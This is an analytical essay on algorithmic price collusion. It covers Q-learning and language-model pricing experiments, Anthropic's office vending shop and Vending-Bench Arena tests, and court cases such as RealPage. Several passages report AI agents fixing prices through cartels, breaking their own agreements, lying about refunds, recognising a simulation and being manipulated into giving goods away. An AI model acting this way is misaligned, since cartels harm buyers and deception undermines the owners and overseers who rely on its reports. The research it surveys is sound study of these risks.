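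Calvano and colleagues have better evidence for the 15-price case than the averaged price war. They calculated each program's best reply to its rival's final strategy. In the setting they examined most closely, both programs were already playing a best reply in about half the sessions, and the average profit gain in those sessions was 0.85, the same as overall. A seller facing a rival that never reacted could have made more by undercutting, so the rival's reaction must have made undercutting a mistake in these sessions. The programs were not far off in the other sessions either. On average, a program gave up 0.2% of the profit available to it, whereas Hansen and colleagues' bandit programs gave up 19% in their least noisy simulations.

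### Too slow to matter?

The 850,000 periods would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 16 years at one every ten minutes. Calvano and colleagues call the time scale an open issue. They add that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it.

One test of how well such training carries over paired programs that had learned with different partners. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. After thousands more periods, less than a tenth of the original training time, the gain recovered to somewhat below its earlier level.

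Den Boer and colleagues point out that, with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, profits after period 165 add less than 0.1% to the total the program is supposed to maximise. The program picks nearly all its prices at random until then, so the high prices it later learns to charge contribute almost nothing to that total. Random pricing happened to be profitable in the 2020 experiment because most of the allowed prices were above the competitive level. When den Boer and colleagues centred the allowed prices on the competitive one, random pricing earned 22% less than competing would have.

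A firm that kept the software for years would still collect the money, and its owners would hardly treat next month's profit as worthless. The discount factor, δ, is itself a proxy for the owners' patience. Raising it towards 1 would better represent patient owners, but Q-learning works badly at values very close to 1. In the two-price market, the share of simulations that ended in working reward and punishment fell towards zero as δ approached 1, even with more exploration. Some combinations of settings may still produce collusion at a high δ. Den Boer and colleagues reply that if someone has to search for those settings, the programs are no longer colluding on their own.

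### The same program on both sides

In the main experiment, both sellers ran the same program with the same settings and allowed prices, and started it at the same time. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. This claim is too strong for the choice of program, since two shops can buy the same product from the same vendor without speaking to each other. It is more convincing for the starting date and the list of allowed prices.

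Den Boer and colleagues also asked whether a firm would choose Q-learning. They compared it with Exp3, a learning method that ignores the rival's prices and has a performance guarantee against any opponent. They scored both methods on discounted profit over the whole run, again with 0 for the competitive level and 1 for the joint-profit level. At δ = 0.9999, two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. If one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner dropped to 0.26. If both switched, they scored 0.37.

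Each firm therefore gains if it alone abandons Q-learning, and both lose if both abandon it. But the comparison provides little evidence about how robust a learned punishment scheme would be. The Q-learner lost to Exp3 mainly because it takes so long to explore. At that discount factor, only about the first 84,500 periods matter, and the Q-learner was still choosing 71% of its prices at random at the end of them.

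The outcome also depends on whether sellers set prices at the same time or in turn. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, two Q-learners took turns and could reach collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly ended in price cycles that stayed above the competitive level but affected the two sellers differently. Q-learning may not be typical, though, because most of the standard learning algorithms in a 2026 comparison ended near the competitive price.

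### Strategy or failed exploration

Q-learners can keep prices high without any threat of punishment. In an early study that Calvano and colleagues discuss, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had Q-learners choose how much to produce. The programs held back output, which raises prices, and held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Programs like that can't punish a rival or be deterred by future punishment, so they held back output because they had failed to learn the more profitable choice.

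In simulations that Abada and Lambin (2020) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*, a few firms each operated batteries, buying electricity to store and sell later. Each firm's Q-learning program tried to maximise profit using only past market prices and its own results. The programs quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early conference summary, presented these outcomes as plain collusion. In the later paper, Abada and Lambin call them "seemingly collusive" and argue that they could come from imperfect exploration rather than from algorithms that are too clever.

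This could happen if a program tries undercutting while its rival is also charging random prices, gets a poor result by chance, and lowers the value stored in that cell. By the time the rival's behaviour has settled and undercutting would be profitable, the program has almost stopped experimenting. It never tries the cut again, so the value is never corrected.

If exploration is the problem, a program that learns more from each period should compete harder. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares two ways of learning. Under asynchronous learning, which the 2020 experiment used, a program learns only about the price it charged. Under synchronous learning, it also calculates what every other price would have earned. For example, if a synchronous program and its rival both charge 6, the program records its profit of 36 and also that a price of 4 would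 have earned 40.

Three economists ran pricing programs that gave future profits no weight, so the threat of retaliation could not affect them. According to the summary by Pakes (2023), perfect synchronous learning led to competitive prices, while asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to the monopoly level. Those high prices can only be a failure to learn, since a program that ignores the future should always undercut a high-priced rival. To learn synchronously, a seller must know enough about demand to calculate what it would have sold at prices it did not charge. Partial knowledge may also help. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), the same three economists found that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous programs changed their prices significantly.

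The team behind the 2020 experiment replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) that the difference lies in how the programs explore. They say that Asker's programs explored mechanically, whereas programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, even when they learn asynchronously. One mechanical method is to fill the table with very high numbers at the start. Each price the program tries then does worse than its number implied, so the program moves on to the next, and it stops exploring once the numbers have come down. Calvano and colleagues had tried this as a variation in 2020, with random exploration switched off, and prices came very close to the level that maximizes joint profit. Their main results used random exploration, enough to try each cell about 20 times in the setting they studied most closely.

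*Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023) accepts that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design. Both sides therefore agree that high prices sometimes result from collusion and sometimes arise without it, and that the rate and manner of exploration help determine which happens. They disagree about which is more common in settings worth worrying about. In October 2026, Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* described the question as disputed and noted that the evidence for collusion comes from markets where every seller runs the same algorithm.

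The evidence from the 2020 experiment favours a learned strategy in many of the sessions, mainly because the programs missed so little of the profit available to them and because prices fell when the programs had no memory. It gives much less reason to expect the same from software in a real shop, which would have to learn in far fewer periods against rivals using other pricing methods.

### Why the source of the high price matters

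Buyers pay the same 1.78 either way. But a high price sustained by punishment should survive better software, because a cleverer program would also find undercutting unprofitable, whereas one that results from failed exploration lasts only until a seller gets a better program. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. They argue that progress in algorithms may in some situations solve the problem instead of making it worse.

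The two cases also call for different remedies. If exploration is at fault, a regulator can try to influence the learning. In Abada and Lambin's electricity market, the outcome came closer to what society would want when small producers had separate algorithms, and when a regulated participant traded in the market while the programs were still learning. If the programs have learned to punish, an authority needs to detect it. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and agencies could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could never do with a human manager. One test would be to force a price cut on each seller in turn, because of den Boer's counterexample. Another would be to compare each program's profit with the most it could have earned against its rival.

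The distinction also determines whether these experiments are evidence about objectives. Each program was set to maximize its own firm's profit, with no weight on the other firm's profit or on buyers' losses. A program that has learned that undercutting brings retaliation is pursuing that objective about as well as it can. Correcting any errors in its beliefs would not lower the price, and its firm would have no reason to complain, so the objective is misspecified only relative to the public's interests.

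A program that has not learned that undercutting is profitable is pursuing the same objective badly. The values in its table are wrong, and correcting them would lower the price, so the fault is closer to a forecasting error, like leaving the rival out of a demand model. A manager who sees profits 40% above the competitive level is unlikely to suspect that the software has failed to learn.

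## Language models as price setters

Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods before their prices settled. A language model can set plausible prices from its first day in a market because it was trained on a great deal of text about business. A Q-learning program has a formula for using the profit it receives after each price, whereas a language model has to interpret written instructions. An instruction to maximise long-run profit doesn't specify how long the long run is, whether to match a rival's price cut, or which profitable actions the owner would object to. The model fills these gaps from its training, so rewording the instruction can change prices in ways the writer did not foresee.

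### Two prompts with the same goal

Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. In that market, the competitive price is 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of market history and the notes it had written in the previous period, because the model otherwise retains nothing between periods. The agents could communicate only through prices and had no information about whether their rival was a person or a program.

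The researchers compared two prompts that made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. One, the profit prompt, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the volume prompt, allowed "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

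The researchers ran each prompt 21 times. A shopkeeper could have written either prompt with the same intention, but the resulting prices differed. With the volume prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and joint-profit prices. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded even the joint-profit price, and total profit came close to the most that two sellers could earn. The reminder about sales gave the volume agents no new knowledge, since agents with the profit prompt consistently agreed, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more.

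Wording meant to lower prices can also fail. Less patient sellers should compete harder, so Fish and colleagues rewrote the volume prompt to say that early profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. Keppo, Li and colleagues got the predicted result in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025) by varying the time horizon in the prompt. Two patient agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 settled about 22% above the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones settled roughly at it. A definite horizon may be easier to follow than a general preference for early profit, although the two experiments also used different models.

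### Notes about price wars

Because the agents write down their plans, researchers can look there for reasons behind the prices. The plans from the main experiment contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and in 221 of those the agent seemed to want to avoid one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote such sentences more often.

An agent's written plan may not be what causes its price, so Fish and colleagues tested the link. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", and let the agent choose its price again. Across 3,024 trials, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, which is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by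 0.038, so deleting the notes can't explain both results, and the content of the notes did matter.

It is less clear that the agents had good reason to fear a price war. With the profit prompt, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by an average of only about 0.01 in the next period. With the volume prompt, the reaction was about a fifth as large. Calvano's Q-learners reacted far more strongly. Under the market's demand formula, a cut from 1.78 to 1.60 would still be profitable if the rival reacted as mildly as the language models did. The agents may have responded more harshly to large cuts than the average shows. Still, the average suggests that the high prices were partly due to a mistaken belief about the rival, as they were for the Q-learners that had not discovered that undercutting is profitable.

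In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the joint-profit level, so using a much more capable model did not restore competition. Even a careful shopkeeper could easily miss the risk, because when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

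### What the agent can see

The prompt only partly determines the price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller makes every sale. Competition there should push prices almost down to cost.

As a benchmark, they paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible ways and ran each pair for ten million periods. Prices ended in the competitive region in 25 of the pairings. Two copies of UCB, the kind of bandit rule that Hansen and colleagues had tested, were the clearest exception and kept prices near the ceiling. Pairs of algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned became competitive within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000.

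Language models did not reliably follow this pattern. Bichler and colleagues compared two kinds of language-model agent. A single-price agent, much like those in the GPT-4 experiment, receives the full record of past prices, including the rival's, and sets one price every period. A distribution agent receives a summary of its own results, without the rival's prices, and gives each allowed price a probability. A simple program then draws prices from that distribution for the next 25 or 50 periods, which costs less because it requires fewer calls to the language model.

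Buyers received 15% of the total gain from trade when two single-price agents kept prices high, and 95% when two distribution agents moved towards the competitive price. The two set-ups differed in several respects, so the researchers returned to Calvano's market and changed parts of the single-price design separately. Asking for a distribution instead of a price left prices at about the joint-profit level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. Combining all the changes cut that excess to 13% of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices. These figures are rough, because each version had only five runs and the runs with less information varied widely.

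The agents' notes changed in the same way. When the agents had full records and could see rival prices, they discussed the rival in at least 96% of their notes, for example how to avoid a price war or hold a high price. When they had only summaries and couldn't see rival prices, they did so in at most 6%. An engineer might choose between these set-ups just to save on computing costs, without thinking of the choice as part of the objective.

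Single-price agents can also cause simple pricing rules to raise their prices. In one run, the rival's program raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it by one step after none. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price. The two split the sales, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price, and the agent kept following. Both reached the price ceiling by period 21. The rule would not have driven prices up against a seller that undercut it.

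Better-informed opponents were harder to exploit. One algorithm that learned from its rival's prices priced a step or two below the language model and earned 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 periods. The language model stopped charging its high price after about 200 periods.

### Markets where the agents differ

Real competitors may buy different software or give it different instructions. Keppo and colleagues found that such differences usually brought prices closer to the competitive level. Two patient agents priced 22% above that level, but the excess fell to 10% when one agent was short-sighted and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. It was 8% when a language model was paired with a Q-learner that was still learning, and 2% when the Q-learner had stopped learning. A difference in model size had almost no effect. A larger and a smaller version together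 priced 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

Adding sellers eventually helped buyers too. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% above it with four and 3% above it with five.

However, differences between models do not always lower prices. Lee put four sellers in one market, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-profit price was 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The table gives results for the last 50 periods, with the profit gain again measured from 0 (competitive) to 1 (joint-profit).

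| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Across the mixed markets as a whole, mixing models made no significant difference to profits. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and usually settled on a higher price than the others, which helped keep prices up in several mixed markets. But Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers it was paired with, because they charged slightly less and took more of the sales.

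In most GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the price that maximizes joint profit that many buyers bought nothing, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. The sellers' notes contained a rule to stay close to rivals' prices but no calculation of profit. In four Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which they described in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, and earned less than half the competitive profit. In both cases the agents pursued the stated objective badly, even from the owner's point of view.

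Even the profitable high prices held without a reliable threat of retaliation. After the first 30 periods, Gemini cut its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts and Claude to 18%. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while its three rivals stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period. The agents mostly passed up this gain, so a more alert competitor could probably have ended the high prices in many of these markets.

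### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

The simplest way to fix an objective written in prose is to add text to the prompt. Garra (2026) tested this and two other remedies in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market. With the profit prompt and no remedy, the average price was 1.73. Adding a warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 1.58, still above the competitive price of 1.47.

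A penalty worked better. The simulation kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged, multiplied it by a probability of detection that rose with prices, and subtracted the result from the profit shown to the agent. The average price fell to 1.51, although the agents did not know the formula and their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed the penalty. The third remedy, a new seller that charged random prices around 1.47, brought the average price of the two original sellers down to 1.33, below the new competitive price of 1.38.

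Garra ran each combination of prompt and remedy only seven times. The penalty also relied on knowing the competitive and joint-profit prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate. With no remedy, the volume prompt produced an average price of 1.40, below the competitive price, whereas GPT-4's prices had settled well above it with the same wording. An instruction that leads one model to compete may therefore have a weaker effect on another.

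Other tests of prohibitions have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion but an external enforcement mechanism did.

### A shop that gave its goods away

All of these markets were simulations in which buyers appeared only as sales figures. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop for Anthropic's staff. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month. The model was instructed to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack.

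Claude lost money running the shop. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claude quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Selling them below cost caused the shop's steepest loss. Customers talked Claude into issuing many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude promised only to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

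Claude could recognise a mistake and still go back to making it. One employee asked why it offered staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claude called this an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The instructions asked for profit and Claude failed to pursue it, so the written objective was not the obvious problem. Some losses came from missing facts, such as what the cubes had cost, but the discounts are harder to explain that way. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the owner's instructions were only part of what the system was built to pursue. The rest came from the developer's training, and a shopkeeper could not read or edit it.

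Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported a second phase that December, which used the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. The shop also expanded to New York and London. Claude could now always see what it had paid for its stock and had better tools for research and customer tracking. The prompt required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Prices rose, and weekly losses largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, but staff had also begun to tire of haggling, so not all of the improvement came from the software.

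Anthropic also added an AI manager, called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the discounts. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Counting only discounts would have made the manager look successful. The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

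Customers could still exploit the new system. One employee proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the shop in their newsroom. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports that the project lost more than $1,000 after users manipulated the agents into giving away goods.

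### Price-fixing in simulated vending markets

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending business for a simulated year. In one version, the Arena, several models run competing machines in the same place and can email one another, so they can make explicit agreements. This was impossible in the experiments where agents communicated only through prices.

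Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the instruction in the simulation was to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Futurism reported that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 earned record sums and, in the Arena, formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., found the model "highly motivated to win" and more prone to concerning actions than earlier models.

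Later Claude models varied in how often they fixed prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and no longer lied about paying refunds. The problem grew again with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 alone initiated price collusion in an Arena test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

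In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the cartel, suggesting that none of the three competing models sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. All three were buying them at $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin on each bottle to become the cheapest seller. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) identifies the other two models as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

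These results show that current models can propose and join a cartel when their instructions do not rule it out. They are weaker evidence of how often a model would do so in a real shop. The score counted only the final balance, and a model could read "whatever it takes" as permission to break rules. Manthorpe also reports that Opus 4.6 recognized that it was in a simulation. A model that thinks it is playing a game may treat price-fixing as a legitimate move.

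### Opposite failures from similar instructions

Claude in the office shop and the agents in the simulated markets all had instructions to make money. But Claude benefited its customers at the owner's expense, while the agents in the simulated markets tried to enrich their owners at the customers' expense.

One possible reason is that different people or programs could lobby the agent in the two settings. The office shop had no rival to bargain with, but its customers could plead for discounts. In the Arena, competing sellers could message the agent to offer a deal. A model inclined to accommodate whoever was talking to it would give discounts in the shop and join cartels in the Arena. This doesn't explain why Fable 5 initiated collusion, or why Sol broke its agreement so quickly. The shop also used older models and a milder instruction. Running the same model with the same prompt in both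 settings would help separate these explanations.

The failures also differ in who would want to correct them. The shop's owner disliked the discounts and changed the system, but an owner might welcome a cartel's profits. A law-abiding owner would still reject an agreement to fix prices, so an instruction to do whatever it takes would be misspecified relative to that owner's wishes as well as the public's interests.

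Stronger profit instructions meant to stop a shopkeeping agent from giving away stock might also make it less willing to compete. For the office shop, Anthropic suggested stronger prompting and, in the longer term, training that rewards sound business decisions. But in the GPT-4 experiment, the prompt that repeated the importance of profit produced the higher prices. Giving away less stock and competing less would both raise profits, so the owner could not tell from the accounts which had happened.

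## Evidence from live markets that algorithms raise prices

Software can help real sellers reach high prices in three ways. People can agree on prices and have software carry out the agreement. Competitors can buy pricing advice from the same vendor or feed their private data into the same product. Separate programs, each working only for its own firm, can also arrive at high prices on their own, as Q-learners and language models have done in the laboratory. Courts and regulators have mostly dealt with agreements and shared vendors. The distinction matters because a cartel's guilty plea is not evidence that programs learn to keep prices high by themselves.

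### Poster sellers who agreed on prices

In April 2015 the US Justice Department announced that David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, would plead guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. Prosecutors said the sellers had agreed on prices for certain posters between September 2013 and January 2014, and that Topkins had written code to make pricing software follow the agreement. Topkins accepted a $20,000 fine.

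Trod, a British poster seller, admitted using repricing software to run a cartel. In 2011 Trod and a rival, GB Eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's British site, and the arrangement lasted until 2015. The Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod £163,371 in August 2016. GB Eye paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

An ordinary repricer would have broken such a deal by undercutting the other seller, so the sellers had to set their software not to undercut each other. This required no unusual technology, since many repricers can exclude particular competitors. The sellers had already decided not to compete, and the software made their agreement easier to keep across many products.

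### One vendor for competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters brought a series of lawsuits against it and about 50 of the largest American apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department filed its own case in August 2024. According to the complaint, as quoted by Common Dreams, competing landlords agreed to give RealPage private information about their rents and other lease terms, and RealPage used it to train and run its software, which then recommended rents and other terms to them.

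Advertised rents are public, but the rent a tenant actually pays is harder to see because the landlord may have offered a free month. Hidden discounts usually make high prices hard to sustain, since a landlord who suspects that rivals are offering them has a reason to do the same. Software that draws on signed leases can remove much of that suspicion.

Recommendations affect rents only if landlords follow them. The complaint alleged that RealPage made recommendations easier to accept than to refuse. Landlords could let the software accept some recommendations automatically, but a property manager who wanted a different rent had to justify it. The software also included features designed to limit rent decreases, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Such a guardrail, like an Amazon seller's minimum price, can keep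 a landlord from renting below cost, but it can also protect the landlord from competition. RealPage has maintained that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did.

Two estimates of the cost to renters differ widely. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), estimated that coordination through the software added an average of $25 a month to the rent of about 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 a month and a total of $3.8 billion for 2023. That total implies about 4.5 million apartments, so the gap comes mostly from the estimated overcharge per apartment. Both estimates rely on models of what landlords would have charged without coordinating.

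Calder-Wang and Kim also found that buildings using the software raised rents in booms and lowered them in busts, compared with other buildings in the same market. Software that merely responds faster to demand would produce the same pattern. A study that compared rents before and after adoption during a boom could therefore mistake better forecasting for coordination.

### The RealPage settlements

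The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage accepted three years of monitoring, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval the following May.

The settlement sets separate rules for running the software and training it, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*. The software may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may still train its models on private data, but the data can't come from active leases and must be at least 12 months old, according to the Justice Department's announcement. The Justice Department also says RealPage may not ask for private market data by phone or email to use in its recommendations, or host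 discussions among landlords about pricing strategies.

Software trained on old data could still recommend high rents. Suppose local landlords' rents rose together while they were all using RealPage. A model trained on those years might predict that a building will lose few tenants if it raises the rent, because tenants in the data had nowhere cheaper to go. It could then keep recommending high rents without using any rival's current price. This is a well-known error in demand models that leave out rivals. Critics of the settlement, quoted by Common Dreams, object instead that landlords can also fix prices using public data.

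The renters' own case ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a federal court in Tennessee had approved by mid-October 2026, Strupp reports. They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund equals about three and a half months of overcharges on Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, or about five weeks on the White House estimate. Settlements depend on each side's chances in court as well as the harm, so the fund's size is not evidence of which estimate is closer.

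Some government cases continue. In July 2026 a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents already covered by the renters' settlements (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The District has since settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

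### Airlines and their shared fare data

Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 make similar allegations about air fares. *Brown v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company*, filed in Virginia on 3 November, and *Ward v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company*, filed in Seattle a day later, accuse major American airlines of sharing private data through ATPCO, a fare database that airlines own. *Airlines Sued Over Shared Fare Data Through ATPCO* (Levine, 2026) summarises both complaints. The defendants have not yet answered them, and no judge has ruled on the claims.

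Airlines have long been able to see one another's published fares through ATPCO. The complaints concern newer data on what travellers search for and what each airline offers in response, including unpublished fares. They also describe PriceEye, a dashboard that flags fares out of line with rivals' and ranks them by their effect on revenue. The plaintiffs argue that an airline has less reason to cut a fare if its rivals can quickly spot and match the cut. As described, PriceEye does not set fares, so the case may be more about sharing information than about automated pricing.

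According to the Brown complaint, the average one-way fare on 693 routes rose 30.7% between early 2022 and early 2026, from $198.71 to $259.66. That increase is weak evidence of coordination because travel was still recovering from the pandemic in early 2022, and airlines' costs have changed since.

ATPCO faced similar accusations in 1992, when the Justice Department sued it and eight airlines, alleging that they had used the fare system to negotiate price increases. The case ended in agreements that restricted what the airlines could share, and these expired in 2003 and 2004.

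### Laws on shared pricing algorithms

New American laws mainly target software that competitors share. In October 2025, New York passed a law barring landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners, whether or not the data are public. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 applies to pricing algorithms in all industries if two or more people use them and they draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. San Francisco and Philadelphia had already restricted rent-setting software in 2024. None of these laws clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that most countries' competition laws would not cover them either,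 because authorities look for communication between firms rather than the pricing rules that produce high prices.

### Finding the software at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence for the independent route comes from petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time since August 2013, so the researchers had very detailed price data, but they had no list of the stations that used the software.

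They looked for sudden changes in each station's behaviour. Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, list the markers in the version that the journal accepted:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its prices reacted to the price of crude oil
- how strongly they reacted to local weather

For each marker, the researchers tested every week and chose as the turning point the one that best separated the station's earlier behaviour from its later behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers had turning points within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations passed this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits when vendors said the software arrived.

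Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. If managers buy it because local competition is getting tougher, for example, comparing the two groups would understate its effect on margins. The researchers therefore relied on decisions made at head office. If a large share of a brand's stations adopted the software at about the same time, the brand had probably supported the change, perhaps with subsidies or training, so a station's own circumstances mattered less to its adoption. This method assumes that head office changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time.

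By these estimates, adopting the software raised a station's margin over wholesale prices by about 15%, but only if the station had local competitors. This makes it less likely that the brands had decided to charge more everywhere or that better demand forecasts caused the increase, since either should also have raised margins at stations without local competitors.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted pricing algorithms, and they then rose by almost 40% relative to markets where none had. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) put the increase in two-station markets at 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. When only one of the two stations adopted, average margins did not change.

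The estimated increases have changed between versions. A 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors gave 9% overall and 28% for two-station markets where both had adopted. The 2021 version, which used three markers and classed about 30% of stations as adopters, gave 9% and 38%. In a July 2024 talk, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Ershov put the increase in fully adopting markets at 30%. Every version shows an increase, but its size is best treated as approximate.

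*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of interacting AI systems, still cites the early figures of 28% and 9% under the heading "Algorithmic Collusion". It describes the 28% as the effect in two-station markets but omits an important condition, that both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing.

### Did the petrol programs learn to collude?

Assad and colleagues found two further signs that the programs had learned not to compete. In the 2021 version of their paper, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The researchers interpret this as the programs learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

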